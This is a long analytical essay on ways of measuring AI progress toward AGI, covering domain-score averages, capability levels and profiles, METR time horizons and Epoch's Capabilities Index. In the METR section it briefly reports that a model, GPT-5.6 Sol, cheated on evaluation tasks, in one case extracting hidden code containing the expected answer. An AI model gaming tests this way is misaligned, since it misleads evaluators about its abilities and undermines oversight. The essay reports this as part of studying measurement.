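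Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the same ten scores. It uses a family of averages,

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the average down more. At p = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for all the scores.

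Suppose one system scores 80% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth, while another scores 60% in all ten.

| Average | Nine at 80%, one at 1% | All ten at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 72% | 60% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 52% | 60% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 9% | 60% |

The first system scores higher on the arithmetic mean but lower on the other two averages, so the choice of average can determine which system counts as "closer" to AGI.

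Each average is right for some situations. If someone drives ten miles, nine of them at 80 miles an hour and one at 1 mile an hour, the average speed is the harmonic mean, about 9 miles an hour, because the slow mile takes an hour. If ten people each drive for an hour, nine of them at 80 miles an hour and one at 1, their average speed is the arithmetic mean, about 72. Mental work can resemble either case. A long project may stall completely if the worker forgets what happened yesterday, while a translator needs no sense of rhythm. No equivalent of fusion's power balance shows how the ten abilities combine.

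Fourati takes the mean of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. The calculation uses 58% as GPT-5's arithmetic mean, from the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Fourati argues that this measure better reflects how minds work, since poor working memory limits people's reasoning, and how engineers think about complex systems, which are often only as good as their weakest component.

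The new figures also have a weakness, because they are most sensitive to scores near zero, the ones that pass marks make least reliable. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's result depends heavily on this choice. If its memory storage score were 1% instead of 0, and nothing else changed, the same formula would give about 36% instead of 24%. A score of 30% would give about 55%, but would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points.

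Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, because two tests can give similar percentages while measuring different things. Contest systems have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which does not show that they have 90% of general intelligence.

Applied to 17 ordinary benchmarks, the formula gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 67%. This is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two can't be used to compare how close the models are to AGI, because they come from different benchmarks and none of the 17 tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Fourati makes the same point, and adds that a system with a bottleneck in any essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI.

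The disagreement about averages matters less near the top of the scale. A system that scores 100% has passed everything, whichever average is used. A system that scores 95% has lost only five points, so it must have at least half marks in every domain. The objection applies mainly to scores in the middle, such as 57%.

### What "57% of the way" would mean

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points on a published list. It would be 57% of the way to AGI only if each point stood for an equal step, as on an interval scale. But a point for remembering a phone number for two days and a point for copying text quickly are equal only because Hendrycks and colleagues gave them equal weight.

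Khoja and Hiscott call GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI", but they expect some of the missing points to be harder to gain than others. They expect ordinary engineering to fix the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and factual accuracy. They think long-term memory storage, which accounts for 10 of the 43 missing points, needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

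Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through the two known totals gives a similar date. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% around September 2028. But memory storage contributed nothing to the rise, and without points for it the score can't go above 90%. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast rests on their judgement of each gap, so the total scores add no support to it.

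The weights are also a matter of choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with no body that was perfect at every mental task would score 50% on this measure, but could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. The LAPITHS score also rates each domain 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the ratings, which treats an ordinal scale as an interval one.

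GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so no set of weights and none of these averages could put GPT-4 ahead. Anyone who accepts the list of domains and the grading can say that GPT-5 is closer to AGI than GPT-4 was, but how much closer depends on the weights and the average used.

### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

CHC theory is well supported as an account of how people differ. But factor analysis works from differences in scores, so it can't detect an ability that everyone tested has to the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability, and a list of abilities drawn from the theory would give no reason to test for it.

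Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the correlations between people's abilities need not hold for AI, so they weight the domains equally to stay neutral about which abilities matter most in a machine. This is a sensible precaution, but it keeps the theory's list of abilities without the correlations that justified it. Whether AI models' scores share their own general factor is a separate question.

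Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in borrowing the list. Because psychologists drew it up before the dispute about AGI, nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a favourite system fail it. But he says the theory's long record doesn't support the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight the results.

Anyone who gives a human test to a machine first has to check measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way for machines as for people. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares skipping this check to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. The paper argues that researchers should stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits until somebody has shown measurement invariance. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both this paper and the AGI definition.

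Most of the direct evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes, and it counts against the tests. These questionnaires often include opposite items, such as whether someone is talkative and whether they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models. People's answers to opposite items had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, but the models' answers had correlations between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite as well. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views. They found that the scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and that some of the correlations were negative.

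These results don't apply directly to tests of ability, because a habit of agreeing distorts a personality score but doesn't help anyone solve an algebra problem. Raven's matrices provide more relevant evidence. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when shown the puzzles as pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when given the same puzzles in words. The picture version, which tests reasoning in people with normal sight, was largely a test of vision for those models. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by giving each version half of the points.

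Measurement invariance is a demanding standard, and researchers who compare human cultures disagree about whether to require it. A defender of the AGI score could also argue that the score doesn't need it. A user can check whether a model recalls a phone number after two days without having a theory of memory. On this view, the score is a checklist of useful things that people can do. This interpretation seems the easiest to defend, but a checklist doesn't show that a model has 57% of a human mind, or that a system that passes every item can do the many things that aren't on it.

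### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which sorts systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general, instead of giving them a percentage of AGI. The approach is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow "Virtuoso". General systems of around 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below "Competent".

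This scale is ordinal, and its makers don't claim otherwise. But applying a phrase like "most tasks" requires a list of tasks, and two people with different lists could place the same system at different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing. They prefer five degrees of generality.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more detailed approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The list differs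 a good deal from Hendrycks and colleagues'. It counts attention and metacognition as faculties, but not mathematics or speed, so researchers have not settled what to test.

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten faculties, they would calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms. They present the ten results as a profile of the system and don't combine them into a total.

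The paper proposes a way to measure progress but shows profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

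A system's tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in software, since that is what people use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues turn search off for such questions and regard it as a workaround that hides weak memory. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide whether to allow tools, but ask that people taking the test at least get the same ones.

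A profile shows where a system is weak without requiring anyone to decide how much mathematical ability makes up for missing memory. It also uses the actual spread of human results instead of pass marks. The human standard can still mislead, because few people would score above the median in all ten faculties, even though a system that did might sound like an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, one in eleven would be.

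Percentiles are also ordinal, and a system slightly better than the best person in the sample gets the same percentile as one a thousand times better. A profile can't rank two systems with different strengths unless someone decides which faculty matters more, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance in real tasks.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) suggests a way to still rank systems without letting strengths offset weaknesses. A system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. But a single weakness can then hide all other progress. If Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains each had such a threshold, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both fail the first level because they lack long-term memory storage.

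## Task length: the METR time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so it does not have to weigh one mental faculty against another.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

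The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

Models fail more often on longer tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

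p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

With natural logarithms, this is the same as a simpler statement about odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not how long the model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

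The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Across all the models, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Later results, and where they run out

In January METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
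|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling times for the same periods were 165 and 109 days, so much of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. In March METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

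The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because there are few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025 and that, because their topics are public, a company could train for them without meaning to. METR's staff reply that money alone doesn't solve this. They helped to build one set of longer tasks, and models seemed to have partly mastered it before it was finished.

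When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon varies widely with how METR scores the cheating attempts. It is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if they count as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

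METR endorsed none of the three figures. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but a measurement that people interpret using the trend can't also independently confirm that trend.

### What 50% leaves out

In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the reluctance to call GPT-6 AGI, gave GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These figures probably belong to another model. Astra came out in September, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's page had logged no update between May and early October. The figures fit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The March correction lowered that model's 50% horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was 63 minutes before the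 correction, which slightly raised 80% horizons.

Whichever model they describe, the two numbers fix the whole curve. Going from 12 hours down to 70 minutes makes the task 10.3 times shorter and raises the odds of success from 1 to 4. So 10.3^β = 4, which makes β about 0.59. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99, and the task then has to be about 2,270 times shorter than 12 hours:

12 hours / 2,270 ≈ 19 seconds.

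At a 90% success rate the horizon is 18 minutes, and at 95% it is 5 minutes. Depending on the success rate chosen, the same fitted curve can therefore support the claim that the model can do a day and a half of skilled work or the claim that it can't be trusted with anything longer than half a minute.

The right success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can run a test and throw away bad attempts may find 50% very useful, but that rate would be too low for running a payroll. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

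The 19 seconds shouldn't be taken literally, though. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it must have the same shape at the top as at the bottom, and a model's results on very long tasks affect its estimated reliability on very short ones. This can give absurd results. METR originally put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 is ahead on both, but the formula puts its 99% horizon at 7 seconds and GPT-5's at 29, because the wider gap between its 50% and 80% figures produces a flatter curve. Nothing in the data suggests that the newer model is really four times worse at this level.

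Kwa thinks METR can't estimate 99% horizons with its current tasks. METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

Minutes form a ratio scale, but they measure the person, and a closeness claim needs them to say something about the machine.

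In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success, but equal steps on that scale are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is another reason to distrust the 19-second figure, since the extrapolation from 70 minutes passes through the range where difficulty hardly changes.

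Tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

The differences are larger outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but Kwa reports that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI points out that models can quickly find facts in texts that would take most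 people days to read. A single horizon for "AI" would have to average over these different tasks, and nobody has proposed a convincing set of weights.

A time horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. METR once gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code. One problem took a contractor 81 minutes and a staff member who maintained that code 5 minutes. Across the problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore says that its horizons describe what a new hire or a freelancer could do in the time, and that an experienced employee would be much faster.

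Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. All of them come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. None involves working with other people or software agents, and few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, which was METR's best reply to this objection in 2025.

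*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and also "getting harder to measure". METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored these tests found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress continued at an exponential rate on some abilities, mostly those where a program can check the result. Companies can train a model on any task that a program can mark, so tests marked this way tend to favour abilities the companies have already trained for.

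### Witkin's case that the update should be zero

*Against the METR graph*, by the research writer Witkin, goes much further than METR's own caveats. Witkin checked 35 families of tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. Eleven families had published solutions and another ten had public questions, so models may have seen this material in training.

Witkin criticizes the human timings more harshly. METR found its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and each task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid the testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win, and he thinks this rewarded them for being slow. They also spent much of their time reading instructions or looking up things an expert would know. When a reader asked how much the graph should change anyone's mind, Witkin answered that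 it should not do so at all.

Other errors make long tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that testers could give up on tasks, that METR mostly cut them off after eight hours, and that METR counted only successful attempts. If two people finish a task in three and four hours and three others give up after eight, METR records its length as three and a half hours.

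METR usually argues that the trend matters more than any single horizon, because the doubling time doesn't change if every timing is too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task, since expertise probably saves more time on a long job than on a three-second choice. That would matter. As a rough calculation, if the shortest timings are correct but o3's 110 minutes should be 11, the horizon has risen 330-fold since GPT-2 instead of 3,300-fold. That is 8.4 doublings instead of 11.7, so the doubling time goes from 207 days to about 290. A forecast for the end of the decade would move well into the 2030s, but the growth would still be exponential.

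A newer re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual horizons. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the results, which METR had not done. Witkin had expected this uncertainty to be enormous, but including it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also change the doubling time.

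An update of zero means a likelihood ratio of 1. That can't be right for the claim that models have become much better at self-contained software tasks, because a rise in time horizon from seconds to hours would be very improbable if they hadn't. Witkin is closer to the truth on the claim that AGI is near, because a system could have a very long horizon on tidy programming tasks and still lack much of what any definition of AGI requires. But the similar trends in other domains should still count as some evidence for that claim.

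### Which horizon would be AGI

Using the trend to measure the distance to AGI requires an end point, and the human time horizon seems the natural choice. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about an hour and a half, based on their human testers' successes and failures. They thought this figure was artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up on hard tasks. o3 had already passed it, but nobody concluded in 2025 that AI had reached the human level, and it is hard to see how the method could supply a better figure.

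The paper's forecasts use one month instead, or 167 working hours. One reason is the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperforms most experts who are given a month for a task could found companies and make new scientific discoveries. The other is that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting large effects, but Ngo had in mind an AI that beats most experts across many kinds of work, whereas METR's threshold is a 50% success rate on software tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast is not about "1-month AGI".

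"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" mentions that an AGI could have an infinite time horizon. People don't become incapable of a project once it passes some length, because they can break it into parts, check their work and ask for help. If the same is true of AGI, every finite horizon is infinitely far from it, and a model's horizon can't be expressed as a percentage of the way there.

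Even with the end point set at one month (167 working hours), the percentage depends on the scale. A 12-hour horizon is 7% of the way there in hours, but 79% of the way in doublings from GPT-2's two seconds. Fithian's result is a reason not to treat either percentage as the amount of progress made, since a doubling in one part of the range can be much harder than in another.

*METR Time Horizons* interprets the January figures as growth of about ten times a year and calls this "suggestive" of AGI in about three years, though it expects the growth to slow. At ten times a year, a five-hour horizon would reach one working month in about eighteen months and two and a half working years in three years. The trend gives no reason to choose one of these horizons over the other as the threshold for AGI.

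METR has also used the trend to assess near-term risk, which requires no such end point. In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the trend by six months, using aggressive assumptions, to judge whether further development would soon be dangerous. It concluded that the risk was low if trends held, but warned that a breakthrough could disrupt them.

### The forecasts of 2025

Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon around mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continued, and in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024–25 continued. By January 2026, Kwa reported, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. The trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, would have given a factor of 2.4, and the 2024–25 trend, a doubling every four months, would have given 4.8. So over those nine months the paper's main forecast was too slow, and its faster one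 was slightly too slow.

Some people had expected much longer horizons. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The commenter tdko compared it with a curve from AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which growth speeds up. The curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and tdko doubted that any model would reach four hours by then. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November.

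Forecasts based on upward-bending curves depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends, as Stine's forecast of near-infinite speeds showed. Kwa notes that in a later model from AI 2027's creators, changing one parameter that controls the bend can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate that parameter.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. One group measured a different time horizon, for answers that a model gives without first reasoning in writing. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra solved nearly all of the group's tasks too.

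The most important forecast for judging closeness to AGI is the date when models reach a one-month time horizon, or 167 working hours. That forecast was still hard to check when METR tested Sol. One of the three ways of scoring the model gave an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which includes 167 hours and nearly every other horizon anyone had predicted.

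## Capability indices: one number from many benchmarks

METR's time horizon became unreliable once the best models could do most of its tasks, and almost every benchmark has the same problem. WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, is now too easy to distinguish between strong models, while today's hardest mathematics tests are too hard to distinguish between weak ones. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind helped fund, describes the method.

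### How the index works

Ho and colleagues give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits to its tasks. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models well, but only over a narrow range.

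In the paper, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard ones. The scores of a third model tested on both kinds show how much harder the hard ones are, which makes the old and new models comparable. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has changed the statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

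### No zero, no unit and no finishing line

Take any positive number k and any number m. Replace every ability C with kC + m, every difficulty D with kD + m, and every slope α with α/k. Then

(α/k) × [(kC + m) − (kD + m)] = α(C − D),

so every predicted score stays the same. With k = 2 and m = 100, for example, GPT-5 moves to 105.3 and the imaginary benchmark to a difficulty of 104 and a slope of 1, but GPT-5's expected score is still 79%. No benchmark result can show which set of numbers is right, so somebody has to choose. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

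The table shows what would happen if Epoch AI had chosen 0 and 1 instead.

| Model | Published index | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 2.2 |

Fable 5.2 is 16% above GPT-5 in one column and 120% above it in the other, so neither percentage means anything. But in both columns, the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This kind of relabelling doesn't affect comparisons between differences or between rates of growth. Epoch AI therefore describes single values and single slopes as meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

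"Halfway to AGI" would survive too, but it needs a value for AGI, and the index has no maximum and no point marked "human". The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one by placing human expertise on the same scale. A commenter objected that the resulting claims couldn't be true as stated, since average people, skilled generalists and domain experts were all still employable.

A more basic problem is again measurement invariance, because the formula gives each benchmark the same difficulty for models and people. Suppose the difficulty estimated from models' results is lower for graduate physics questions than for a set of visual puzzles, but a person scores 10% on the physics and 95% on the puzzles. The person's ability would have to be below the difficulty of the physics and above the difficulty of the puzzles, which is impossible because the puzzles have the higher difficulty.

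### Whether ten points are always the same size

According to Epoch AI, a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability* that this equal spacing comes from the choice of curve, not from the data. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. If the curve were a straight line from 0% to 100%, the first gain would take less than a third as much extra ability as the second.

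Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did, so the scores can't show which steps on the scale are equal. Lewis grants that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, since each model's position depends on many benchmarks. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

The choice of scale matters more when people ask whether AI progress is steady or exponential. Ho and colleagues found that a linear function of ability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so a steady climb on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis thinks neither graph shows the true shape of progress. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from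 Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would exceed all previous progress in AI, and few people who used both models would agree that it did.

### What the index shows about the pace of progress

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

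Early detections of such changes call for some caution. In tests on synthetic data, Ho and colleagues' detection method usually caught a doubling in pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace hadn't changed. Even if it caught every real doubling, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The 2024 change is better supported, because two years of later results have stayed on the steeper line.

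Lewis accepts that the trend has accelerated but suspects that the choice of benchmarks is the cause. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where the new models were strong. If the mix of tests shifts towards the newest models' strengths, their general score rises faster than their overall ability. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is consistent with this explanation. Lewis also finds no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, but calls this evidence as a whole far from conclusive.

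In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist split the trend by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This difference in timing makes it less likely that the acceleration came from a fault in the index that stretched the scale for every company at once. It fits better with Lewis's explanation, because tests that favour reasoning would raise the scores of whichever company trained for reasoning first. Because the two accelerations happened at different companies, they don't add up to a fourfold acceleration of the field.

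In 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record on the index with a score of 174, which was above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google DeepMind, however, reported in October 2026 that its internal index had grown steadily. Both findings can be right, because equal steps on one index may not be equal on an index built from other benchmarks, and one company's models need not follow the trend across the field.

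Epoch AI also compares groups of models by the difference in their scores. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, or about four months. This gap is more useful than any single score, and measuring it doesn't require deciding what score would count as AGI.

A general score can also hide what a model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra, with 166 overall, scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains, and there is no natural way to count benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight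 in the index.

### Whether there is one ability to measure

The formula assigns each model a single number whether or not the model has a single ability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the formula would fit badly if they didn't. Psychologists proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain the same pattern in people's test scores.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, across 591 models and twelve tests. It also reports that the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the title of their article, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the pattern indicates AGI or "achievement", meaning knowledge and skill a model has picked up in training.

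In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that such a factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on results from a public leaderboard of open models, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

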